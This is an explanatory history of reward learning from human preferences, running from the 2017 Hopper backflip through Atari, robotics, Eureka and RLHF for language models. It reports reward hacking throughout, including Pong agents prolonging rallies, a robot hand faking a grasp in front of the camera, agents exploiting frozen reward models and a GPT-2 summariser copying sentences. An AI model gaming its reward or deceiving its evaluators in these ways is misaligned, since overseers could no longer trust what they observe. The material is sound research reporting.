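Adding up the spin over a run gives the total angle the robot has turned through, so the core of this reward counts backward turns and subtracts forward ones. A Hopper that rocks back and forth therefore loses on the way forward roughly what it gained on the way back, which closes most of the loophole that let Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle earn rewards by riding in circles. The weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 look like the kind of guesses designers had always made.

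The formula has no term for landing. A robot that lands well can push off into another flip, so the formula rewards good landings indirectly. A person comparing two clips, however, can directly prefer the one with the cleaner landing.

The hand-written reward produced backflips, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from human answers. It published animations of both so that readers can compare them. The verdict comes from people who were developing the rival method, and they reported only one attempt at writing the reward. The comparison of two hours spent writing the reward with less than one spent giving answers is also rough, because it leaves out the work of building the system that learned from those answers.

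"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says in its introduction that it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward that would produce these behaviours. OpenAI's announcement includes such a reward for the backflip, in six lines of code. The backflip was awkward to specify, but people who knew the robot could write a reward for it in an afternoon.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) reused the 2017 backflip formula in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. They used it to simulate a judge, and their Hopper learned to flip from the judge's answers. They took this as a sign that their method could learn behaviours whose rewards are difficult to write, although every answer had come from a written reward.

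By 2023, a language model could also write a reward function for a backflip. In *Text2Reward*, published that year, researchers had GPT-4 write the reward code from an instruction in ordinary language. A Hopper trained on the backflip reward succeeded in all 100 runs they checked, and one trained on a front flip reward succeeded in 99. The researchers judged success by watching videos, as the 2017 team had, but they also counted the successes, which the 2017 team had not done.

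A double backflip is a better example of a task whose reward is hard to write as a rule for single moments. When the Hopper is upright in mid-air after one full turn, its sensors can give the same readings as after two. A reward that depends only on the current readings and action can't distinguish those moments, however carefully someone chooses the weights. The 2017 reward model for robots had this limitation because it predicted reward from one step at a time. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used a reward model that takes the preceding steps into account. With that model and 300 human answers, the Hopper learned to turn over twice in each jump, which it failed to do with a reward model that scored single moments.

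### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method, one or two at a time, to see which mattered. In these tests, the simulated judge gave 700 answers for each robot and 5,500 for nearly all of the Atari runs. The researchers averaged the results over five runs for the robots and generally three for the games. The results are therefore statistically more reliable than those from the experiments with people, but they provide less evidence about how people judge.

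When the researchers asked about single moments instead of 1.5-second clips in the robot tasks, the results were much worse, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. The reward model learned more per question from longer clips, though less per frame. In the Atari games, people also found longer clips easier to judge because a single frame lacks context. For example, a picture of a ball in the middle of the Pong table doesn't show which way the ball is going.

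In another test, the judge gave the exact total of the hidden reward for each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robots, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though a total carries more information. The researchers think this is because the size of the rewards varied so much. They trained the model to reduce its squared error. A 10 percent error on a clip worth 100 points has a square of 100, while predicting 0 for a clip worth 1 point gives a squared error of just 1. Training would then mostly reduce errors on large rewards and do little to correct errors on small ones. With comparisons, the model only has to get the order of the clips right.

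In the Atari games, the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, which removed the problem. Scores worked better on some games and comparisons on others. The advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks may therefore have had more to do with how the network learned than with what a comparison can express. The researchers used comparisons mainly because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring, which the researchers noticed most on the robot tasks and the new behaviours.

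On some tasks, choosing pairs of clips at random worked better than choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed. Rahtz's code uses random pairs because his early experiments suggested that they made training more likely to succeed. It also uses a single reward model, requests comparisons at a constant rate and does not account for random mistakes in the answers. Agents trained with it still learned to play Pong from simulated answers and to drive alongside other cars in Enduro from human answers, so simple tasks can be learned without the features it omits.

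**Early answers only.** The most serious failure came when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training and then stopped asking.

### Endless rallies in Pong

On Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played rallies that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

According to the paper, the situations an agent meets change as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses the ball most of the time, so a judge who sees only its early play will see many lost points and hardly any won ones. The reward model can then learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good.

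DeepMind puts the rallies down to the excessive rewards that a reward model can predict for unfamiliar situations once the answers stop.

Rahtz's reproduction hints at a possible source of the excess in Pong. His reward model seemed to predict a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although it had learned from a simulated judge whose preferences depended only on points. Suppose that a hit is worth 0.02, a lost point −1 and a won point 1. An agent that can win a point within a few hits should do so, since it would need 50 hits to earn as much. The small reward is then harmless, and probably useful, because it helps a beginner learn to return the ball. But if the model has seen too few won points to learn their value, and predicts 0 for them, the agent earns 0.02 for every hit and nothing for winning the rally. Its best policy is then to keep the rally going forever. The accidental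 shaping that may have helped agents with 1,400 answers can therefore mislead an agent whose reward model gives no reward for winning points.

This is reward hacking of a learned reward, and it resembles older failures of hand-written rewards, such as the CoastRunners boat that collected targets and never finished its race. But a person who was still comparing clips could have corrected the Pong reward by preferring a won point to a dull rally, without anyone having to diagnose the fault and write a new term. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

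### A hand in front of the camera

Continued feedback does not help when the judge is wrong. In one example from OpenAI's announcement, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video although the hand was empty.

The evaluators preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, and the reward model learned to predict that preference correctly, unlike in the Pong runs, where it mispredicted what the judge wanted. Asking the evaluators to compare more clips from the same camera would have produced more approval for the same trick.

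The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth. OpenAI says that this addressed "this particular problem", which is fair wording, because somebody first had to notice that the hand was empty and then find a visual cue that would expose it. Designers of written rewards go through much the same cycle of watching, diagnosing and repairing, except that here the researchers repaired what the evaluators saw.

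A simulator also computes exactly where the hand and the object are, so a programmer could have checked for a real grasp in this case. The contractors who judged the robots had a simpler problem with the camera. Their guide warned that they wouldn't be able to judge many pairs in the pendulum task because the pendulum would be off the side of the screen.

### Known answers and home videos

The 15 tasks with a hidden reward show that ordinary people, working quickly and making mistakes, can supply enough information to train a deep network. Nobody had shown this before on tasks of this size. But the tasks are a poor test of whether people can convey an unwritten goal, because these goals already existed in writing, both in code and in the contractors' guide.

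The guide often followed the reward closely. The standard Hopper task rewards forward speed and staying up, and the contractors were to look first at movement to the right and then at height. For the Reacher task, they were to rate an arm that was close to its target for part of the clip and far away for the rest below one that stayed at an intermediate distance throughout. If one arm spends half the clip 0 centimetres from its target and half at 10, and another stays at 5, their average distances are equal, but their average squared distances are 50 and 25. The contractors were therefore being asked to judge clips somewhat as a penalty on squared distance would.

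The contractors worked toward assigned goals rather than their own so that the hidden reward could measure whether the agent had learned what they wanted. As a result, they acted largely as slow and slightly unreliable versions of the simulated judge, with Enduro the main exception.

The human results also come from a single run for each task, whereas the researchers averaged five runs for the simulated judge on the robots and three on the games. Luck can decide whether a run succeeds, as with the moving dot in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, where the same settings worked only one time in three. If human feedback on Qbert had been that unreliable, a single run would have had a two-in-three chance of failing, and the failure would have looked the same as one from a method that never works. Single successes on the Ant and in Enduro likewise don't show that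 the method works reliably there. A few irregularities had known causes unrelated to learning. For instance, the Hopper's uneven progress came from one contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

The direct evidence about goals without a ready-made reward therefore comes from the backflip, the one-legged run and the level driving. The researchers gave the feedback for all three and judged the results themselves. The contractors' guide includes a line for the level driving, which asks them to avoid both passing and being passed, but according to the paper the researchers gave that feedback. They published persuasive videos but reported no success rates and no verdicts from anyone outside the team. The results are unlikely to have been flukes, since Rahtz later got the level driving to work and others taught the Hopper a harder flip from human feedback.

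All three behaviours took place in simulators, where the agent could easily get plenty of practice, and a person could tell good from bad in a second or two of video. They were not much like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the paper's opening examples. When the results came out, Amodei said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the work was limited to very simple environments. He hoped for uses including driving, organising events, writing and technical support.

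## Human judgements in games and robotics, 2018 to 2026

When an agent starts by acting at random, most of the early clips show aimless behaviour, and choosing between two of them gives the reward model little information. Comparisons are also slow. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a person conveys only a few hundred bits of information per hour this way, about enough to store one short sentence.

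In "Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018), a person showed the agent how to play before anyone judged its play. Three of the paper's six researchers had worked on the 2017 method, which used human judgements without demonstrations.

### Demonstrations first

An expert tester recorded three to nine runs of each game, and the agent first trained to imitate them. It then practised while a judge compared clips of its play and a reward model learned from the judge's answers, much as in 2017. The recordings stayed in the agent's memory throughout. In some experiments, a program also added comparisons that needed no judge, by pairing a clip of the agent's early play with a clip of the tester's and marking the tester's as better.

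Six of the nine games came from the 2017 set, and the researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, presumably because a simulated judge that compares clips by points has to rate most early pairs as ties. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

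The table gives average scores. The agents in the third column learned from demonstrations, comparisons that needed no labelling, and 6,800 simulated answers, which a person would take about nine hours to give. The agents in the last column learned from the demonstrations and the game's real score.

| Game | Tester | Agent with comparisons | Agent with the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
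| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

According to the paper's summary, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It also describes the agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, a level that even perfect imitation could not have reached. In Pong, though, the human tester was a weak player who lost by eight points on average.

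In six games the agent stayed well below the tester. The comparisons only partly explain this, since an agent with the real score also fell far short of the tester in five of the six. Seaquest is the clearest case where the training reward failed to match the aim of the game. The player's submarine has to surface for air, which the agent never learned to do. The researchers had replaced the ends of games with a small penalty, and the reward from the extra time for shooting outweighed it. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly. A judge who sees 10 points against 11 gives the same answer as one who sees 10 against 100, so the reward model had trouble learning how much more valuable it was to bring divers to the surface than to shoot another fish.

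In 2017, human judges succeeded in training an agent to play the racing game Enduro, but a simulated judge failed, and the agent scored 0 with 5,500 simulated answers. Ibarz and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, and their agent scored 1,600 with 6,800 simulated answers and no demonstrations. The simulated judge's failure could therefore be overcome either by using human judges or by using an algorithm that explored better.

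### Judges who tried to help

When contractors replaced the simulated judge, the results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Part of the decline came from the contractors' mistakes, which affected between 5 and 10 percent of their answers. These mistakes mattered little in most games but seriously hurt the results in Montezuma's Revenge.

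The remaining problems came from well-intentioned feedback. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors favoured hitting the ball over scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless movement because the reward model scored it highly.

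A contractor in this position rewards steps that usually lead to success, as reward designers had done since the 1998 bicycle work. Using comparisons means people don't have to write the reward as code, but it doesn't give them a better idea of which steps are safe to reward.

### A frozen reward model

The 2017 experiments had shown that an agent could go wrong if the judges stopped giving feedback early. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been safer, because the reward model had learned from comparisons throughout a successful training run.

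The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one whose reward model was still learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose steeply while the actual score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

A reward model that had trained one agent to a good score could therefore make the next one perform badly. This was probably because people had compared clips of only the first agent, and the second, learning from scratch, met situations that nobody had judged. People who are still giving feedback can mark down reward hacking as soon as it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues saw it persist only after feedback had stopped, though they saw temporary episodes during ordinary training, especially when the feedback contained mistakes.

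If this holds outside Atari, a reward model needs people available for as long as agents train on it, so one team can't finish it and hand it to another. The amount of time this takes from those people therefore matters a good deal.

### Fewer answers from the same practice

The 2017 method's learning algorithms used each stretch of experience once and then discarded it, because the reward model kept changing and old rewards went out of date. Other algorithms store experience and train on it repeatedly. They need far less practice, but their training easily goes wrong when the stored rewards become inconsistent.

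*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) fixed this by relabelling past experience. Each time the reward model changes, the program replaces every stored reward with a new prediction. Suppose a walking robot once dragged a leg, and the first reward model gave that step 0.8. After fifty more answers from the judge, the improved model gives it −0.2. Without relabelling, the learner keeps training on the old 0.8, and the robot goes on dragging its leg. Relabelling takes some computation but none of the judge's time.

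PEBBLE also has the robot practise for 10,000 steps before the judge answers any questions, with a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has been in before. The first clips the judge sees therefore show a variety of movements, whereas a random policy would mostly twitch.

With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A modernised version of the 2017 method received at least as many answers but did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six simulated robot-arm tasks. Relabelling greatly improved performance in the task where the team tested it separately, and the early exploration improved it further.

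The team then made the comparisons themselves. The Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 for the 2017 method. A four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200 comparisons, and the trainers could choose which leg.

Their most telling example involved a task that already had a reward. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's standard walking reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. Someone had written that reward with care and many researchers had used it, but the score did not reveal the problem. With 200 comparisons, the team got the robot to walk on both legs. Human feedback was invented for cases much like this one. The evidence again consists of videos and the trainers' own account, and the trainers had designed the algorithm, so they presumably knew which clips would teach it most.

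### How much a wrong answer costs

Nearly all of PEBBLE's results come from a simulated judge that never makes a mistake. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with imperfect simulated judges. One gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Another chooses at random between clips of similar quality, a third calls such pairs a tie, and a fourth declines to answer if both clips are poor. The fifth gives each step 10 percent less weight than the one after it, so in a 50-step clip the first step counts for about half a percent as much as the last.

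Existing methods did fairly well with judges who gave ties or declined to answer. On the four-legged robot, these judges were more useful than the perfect one, which always had to pick a winner. The methods often did poorly when judges gave wrong answers. The 2017 method had allowed for 10 percent of answers being random, but a similar allowance brought only marginal gains here.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports PEBBLE's scores on a scale where 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward. A judge that gave wrong answers 10 percent of the time lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.82 in a running task and from 0.94 to 0.55 in another task. The short-sighted judge did not visibly lower the score in either.

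Higher error rates hurt much more. *RIME* (2024), which introduces an algorithm for unreliable judges, measured PEBBLE's scores in two walking tasks, out of a possible 1,000:

| Wrong answers | Two-legged robot, 500 answers | Four-legged robot, 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 749 | 292 |
| 20% | 490 | 171 |
| 30% | 230 | 125 |

*RIME* reports that doubling the number of answers helped PEBBLE only slightly when some of them were wrong. In principle, more answers should make up for less accurate ones. By the standard formula, a yes-or-no answer carries 0.53 bits of information if it is wrong 10 percent of the time and 0.28 bits if it is wrong 20 percent of the time, so twice as many of the less accurate answers should carry about as much information. Most likely the reward model is flexible enough to memorise the wrong answers along with the right ones, and adding more of both doesn't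 prevent that. The loss isn't inevitable, since the paper's own algorithm did better than PEBBLE in most cases with half as many answers.

The contractors in the Atari study slipped 5 to 10 percent of the time, which puts them at the mild end of this table. Slips are also the easiest errors to tolerate, because they aren't biased in any one direction. People who reward every hit in Pong, or who mistake a hand in front of the camera for a grasp, make the same error each time, and *B-Pref* includes no judges who err in this way.

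### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues went further in 2022 and argued that even a careful judge goes by regret, not by the summed reward that the 2017 formula assumes. In a task without chance events, a clip's regret is:

regret = (best return available at the start of the clip) − (reward earned in the clip + best return available at its end)

Regret is zero if every action was as good as possible, and grows with each poor one.

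Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. Two clips, each two steps long, start five steps from the destination. In clip A, the van drives towards the destination. In clip B, it drives the other way and picks up a coin worth 1 point.

| | Clip A: towards the destination | Clip B: away, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −1 |
| Best return at the start | −5 | −5 |
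| Best return at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

The summed-reward formula gives clip B a 73 percent chance of being preferred, but the same formula applied to regret gives clip A a 95 percent chance. Most people would surely choose A, since the van in B has gained a coin and lost four steps.

The delivery-van test in which regret predicted people's answers slightly better used a game of this kind. Two details make the result stronger than the small difference in fit suggests. When Knox and colleagues looked only at pairs whose summed rewards differed by the same amount, people's choices still depended on where the clips began and ended, which the summed-reward formula ignores. And with the first batch of comparisons, policies learned with the summed-reward formula did worse than acting at random, so the researchers collected a second batch solely to give that formula a better chance.

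Judging clips by regret also avoids the problem of the unknown constant, because a constant that reverses the goal also changes which clips have low regret. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the best behaviour, while comparisons based on summed reward may not be.

To judge the van's route by regret, however, a person has to know roughly what the best route would have been. The people in the experiment had learned the rules and played the game, but nobody knows the best available movement for a Hopper in mid-air, let alone for one robot in a swarm.

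*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what the 2017 method learns if people judge by regret. The method fits its reward model as if people compared sums of reward, but the model would learn to predict how far each step falls short of the best one. In the example, it would give 0 to both steps in clip A, and −2 and −1 to the steps in clip B. An agent trained on those numbers would still drive straight to the destination.

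Without chance events, the predicted number equals the true reward plus the change in the best available return. That change is a potential-based bonus, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 does not alter which behaviour is best. The mistaken assumption therefore tends to produce a helpfully shaped version of the right reward. It does not determine the unknown constant, so the danger in tasks that can end early remains.

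*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* later tried to change people's judgements instead of the formula used to model them. Displaying each clip's summed reward or regret beside it moved people's answers towards that measure. Teaching people to work out the measure themselves also did this, and is more practical because the display requires a reward function that somebody has already written. Answers from people taught about regret led to near-optimal driving more often. Teaching summed reward made people follow that formula more closely, but the policies learned from their answers were comparatively poor. The effect of the summed-reward lesson carried over to a new game about a spaceship, but the effect of the regret lesson did not, probably because people were tired.

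Training the judges gives up part of the method's original appeal, which was that people could say which clip they preferred without learning any theory. A judge who has practised computing regret has learned part of a reward designer's job.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Reward design by hand had changed little in the meantime. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey from that year in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said the results were less than optimal. Ma and colleagues gave the job to GPT-4. Their system, Eureka, works in rounds:

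1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and a description of the task in words. It writes 16 different reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each of them in a fast simulator.
3. It scores each policy with a measure of success that comes with the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a report on how each of its terms behaved during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

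For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, which used up to 400 reward functions. Without the report in the last step, scores on nine tasks fell by 28.6 percent on average.

This is the trial-and-error cycle that the driving researchers had described, run faster than any person could manage. Eureka's rewards beat those written by the experts who had designed the tasks in 83 percent of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent. The learning algorithm's settings favoured the experts, because they had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards, but the experts had probably not tried 400 versions each. Eureka also helped a simulated hand spin a pen between its fingers for many turns in a row, which no one had managed before.

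Eureka's rewards were often unlike the experts'. A few were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards and still worked much better. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from an expert's reward, it did better than either the expert or Eureka alone, even if the expert's reward was poor. They suspect that people know which quantities matter but are bad at combining them. The effort weights in the various Hopper rewards vary widely, which fits that explanation.

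So the part of the 2017 argument about the labour of writing rewards is now much weaker. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and current models write far better code.

Human judgement remains in the third step, because Eureka needs a measure of success, and people had supplied it in these experiments. For 20 of the tasks, the measure was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Such a reward, like the single point for a finished stack of bricks, gives a beginner nothing to learn from. Eureka turns it into one that a robot can learn from, which solves the shaping problem but doesn't help a person who cannot write down what counts as success.

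Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, and tested what happens when the measure is missing or wrong. A person watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and described what to change, and GPT-4 turned the comments into new reward code. Then 20 people unfamiliar with the project watched a video of this runner and a video of one that Eureka had produced by maximising the official measure. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human feedback, although it was slower. Its gait was steadier and looked safer.

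People could immediately see a problem that the official measure did not capture. A few sentences from a person were enough to correct it, which took far less work than hundreds of comparisons, and the result was readable code. But the person still had to watch the robot, and the researchers still needed a comparison of two clips to tell whether they had succeeded.

Human judgement has therefore moved from training to checking, at least in simulators. Some later systems use it in the search again. One is Revolve, which evolves reward code using human feedback. *ROOT* (2026), a paper on rewards for behaviours that a user describes, lists Revolve among its predecessors.

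### Reward models for real robots

A language model can write a reward for the Hopper because the simulator has a variable for the height of its torso. The reward for cleaning a table in a real kitchen has to come from camera images, since no variable records whether the table is clean.

In 2017, the approach was to train a reward model from scratch on judgements about one task. Most current work starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on vast numbers of images and texts that can answer questions about a picture. This model can replace the human judge. Someone describes the task in a sentence, and the model compares two attempts and picks the one closer to the goal. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that several of the newer papers cite, trains a reward model on this kind of feedback instead of a person's. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward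 Modeling* (2025) omits the reward model.

The vision-language model can instead serve as the reward model and grade the robot's attempt directly. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses this approach to produce rewards while the robot is learning. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys research on models that grade how far a robot has got with its task.

*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models as graders on recordings of real robots, using labels that people had checked. The most accurate overall was a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, which the researchers had trained specifically to grade robots. It beat much larger general-purpose models, including leading commercial ones. The general-purpose models were unreliable because they could do well with one robot or room and badly with another.

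*RoboReward* found that accuracy on recordings helped robots learn, both in simulation and on real robots. It also found that even small mistakes in the reward could noticeably impair a robot's learning, and it calls reward modelling a key bottleneck for reinforcement learning in the real world. Longer tasks with several stages, such as clearing and wiping a table, remain for future work.

The Atari results suggest that if a general-purpose reward model stays frozen during training, an agent that practises against it for long enough may find behaviour that the model overrates. Testing the model on recordings cannot settle whether this will happen. Real robots practise slowly, which gives some protection. A vision-language model that judges from one camera also has no better view than the people who mistook an empty hand for a grasp.

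Recent work still uses comparisons. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons between whole attempts to train a reward model meant for many robots and tasks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also collects the reason behind each preference, because two clips differ in many ways and a choice alone doesn't show which difference decided it. If the contractors in Pong had been able to add "because it hit the ball", somebody might have noticed that they were teaching the wrong goal.

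People also correct robots directly, by pushing an arm aside or taking over the controls when something is about to go wrong. This approach is as old as the 2017 method, and *Large Reward Models* cites a recent example from the journal *Science Robotics* in which people stay involved while a robot learns precise manipulation. A correction conveys much more than a choice between two clips, because it shows what to do at the moment the robot was going wrong. However, the person must again be able to do the task with the robot's body, which is usually no obstacle with a two-fingered gripper and a table. Nobody could steer the Hopper by hand, so it made comparisons seem more necessary than they are for many of the jobs people want robots to do.

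## From robots to language models, 2018 to 2026

A year after the backflip experiment, Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that the same method could work for almost anything a person does at a computer, from answering emails to running a business. Such tasks have no score, but the person who wants them done can usually tell whether they went well. Their programme, reward modelling, assumed that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They supported the second assumption with a comparison from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed route is quick. They conceded that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question takes as much work as giving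 it, unless the answer comes with an explanation.

Some work is too long or too technical for one person to judge. Someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel can't read every draft, so Leike and colleagues suggested that other agents, trained the same way on easier jobs, could summarise the plot and check the prose. The researchers didn't know whether these agents' mistakes would accumulate. They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, which critics later took up.

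### Why a summary is like a backflip

Anyone who has read an article can tell a good summary of it from a poor one, but writing a formula for the difference is as hard as writing one for good hopping. The usual formula, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Shared wording tends to accompany good summaries, as forward speed tends to accompany good hopping, but it doesn't guarantee them. If the person wrote "the dog bit the postman", then "the postman bit the dog" gets full marks on the simplest version of ROUGE because it contains the same words.

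*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how well ROUGE stands in for human judgement. When people compared summaries from a model trained only on human examples, ROUGE agreed with their choices about 57 percent of the time. For summaries from a better model, trained on human judgements, agreement fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance. Given a correct summary and a copy with the people's roles swapped, a reward model trained on comparisons scored the correct one higher 97 percent of the time.

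People can demonstrate how to write a summary, but they couldn't demonstrate the Hopper's task. Stiennon and colleagues argue that imitating human-written summaries isn't enough, because this training penalizes an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym and teaches the model to write like the careless contributors as well as the careful ones.

### From story endings to InstructGPT

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Three of them had worked on the 2017 paper. They used 5,000 comparisons to train the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style.

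The results were worse for summaries. The model became a "smart copier" that lifted whole sentences from the article, and the hired judges preferred these copies to summaries written by people. The judges had been asked to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. They were rewarding copying, which usually goes with accuracy, as the contractors who judged Pong had rewarded hitting the ball.

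Stiennon and colleagues took much more care with their judges, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and comparing their choices with the researchers' own. In 61 percent of comparisons, people preferred the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts to those the posters had written themselves. For a model ten times larger that was trained only on example summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

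*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied human feedback to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, rather than to single tasks. People preferred answers from the paper's InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion adjustable weights, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

### One answer, one reward

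A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers had rewarded each of the Hopper's steps, but for a language model, the reward model scores only the finished answer rather than each token. With no discounting, the whole answer then counts as a single action, and the 2017 formula compares the two answers' scores directly, without summing rewards.

This removes some of the old difficulties. Comparisons still can't reveal a constant added to every reward, but the constant no longer matters because each answer earns exactly one reward, however long it is. Two answers to the same prompt also start from the same situation, which Wilson and colleagues could arrange only by resetting a simulator. And if nothing follows the answer, there is no later event to consider, such as a crash just after a clip ends, so a judge who goes by regret will choose the same answer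 as one who goes by summed reward. That problem returns in a long conversation, where an answer can please the user now and cause trouble three questions later.

The feedback is also less specific. If a 300-word answer contains one false sentence, the whole answer gets one low score, and the training algorithm has to identify which words caused it.

Language models also had a better starting point than the simulated robots. An untrained Hopper mostly twitches, but a pretrained language model has learned to predict vast amounts of text and can write fluently before the first comparison. The reward model starts from a pretrained network too, so it doesn't have to learn what words mean from people's choices. This is probably why 5,000 comparisons could change a model's writing style, when a single Atari game had taken 5,500.

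### Staying near the starting model

Reinforcement learning can quickly destroy that fluency. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for positive text and placed no other limit on it, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The starting model gives that answer with probability ρ(y|x) (rho), the model in training gives it with probability π(y|x) (pi), and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If training raises an answer's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the ratio π/ρ is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the answer's score by 0.46 points.

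The best policy under this reward multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An invented prompt with only three possible answers shows the effect:

| Answer | Starting probability | Predicted reward | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull but acceptable | 99% | 1 | 0.4% | 93% |
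| Good | 1% | 2 | 99.6% | 7% |
| Gibberish that the reward model overrates | 1 in a trillion | 3 | 2 in a million | almost 0 |

Without a penalty, the best policy would produce only gibberish. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, it mostly gives the good answer and avoids the gibberish, because the starting model would almost never have written gibberish. With β at 0.5, it hardly improves on the starting model.

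The penalty discourages strange answers that are overrated, but does much less to prevent ordinary ones, such as the confident, well-written falsehoods a starting model might produce anyway. Ziegler and colleagues saw an extreme case when a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward while training still favoured natural language. They had told the judges to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem when it had finished.

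### Judging in batches

The 2017 experiments had found that feedback must continue during training, or an agent may end up playing endless rallies in Pong. Ziegler and colleagues compared having people judge only the starting model's text with having them keep judging as the model changed. The choice made no difference for the story styles. For Reddit summaries, people preferred the model trained with continuing feedback on 64 percent of posts according to the paper's results table, or 71 percent according to its introduction.

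But collecting feedback continuously was hard. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time anyone noticed a careless judge, their answers might already have gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended a compromise in which researchers collect a batch of comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy learns, then collect another batch from the new policy. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same cycle, though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

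Between batches of human judgments, the policy trains against a frozen reward model, an approach that had worked badly in Atari. Stiennon and colleagues tested the risk by training policies with weaker and weaker drift penalties. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. The penalty makes it workable to collect judgments in batches, but someone still has to choose its strength and collect new judgments in time.

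### Borrowed from control

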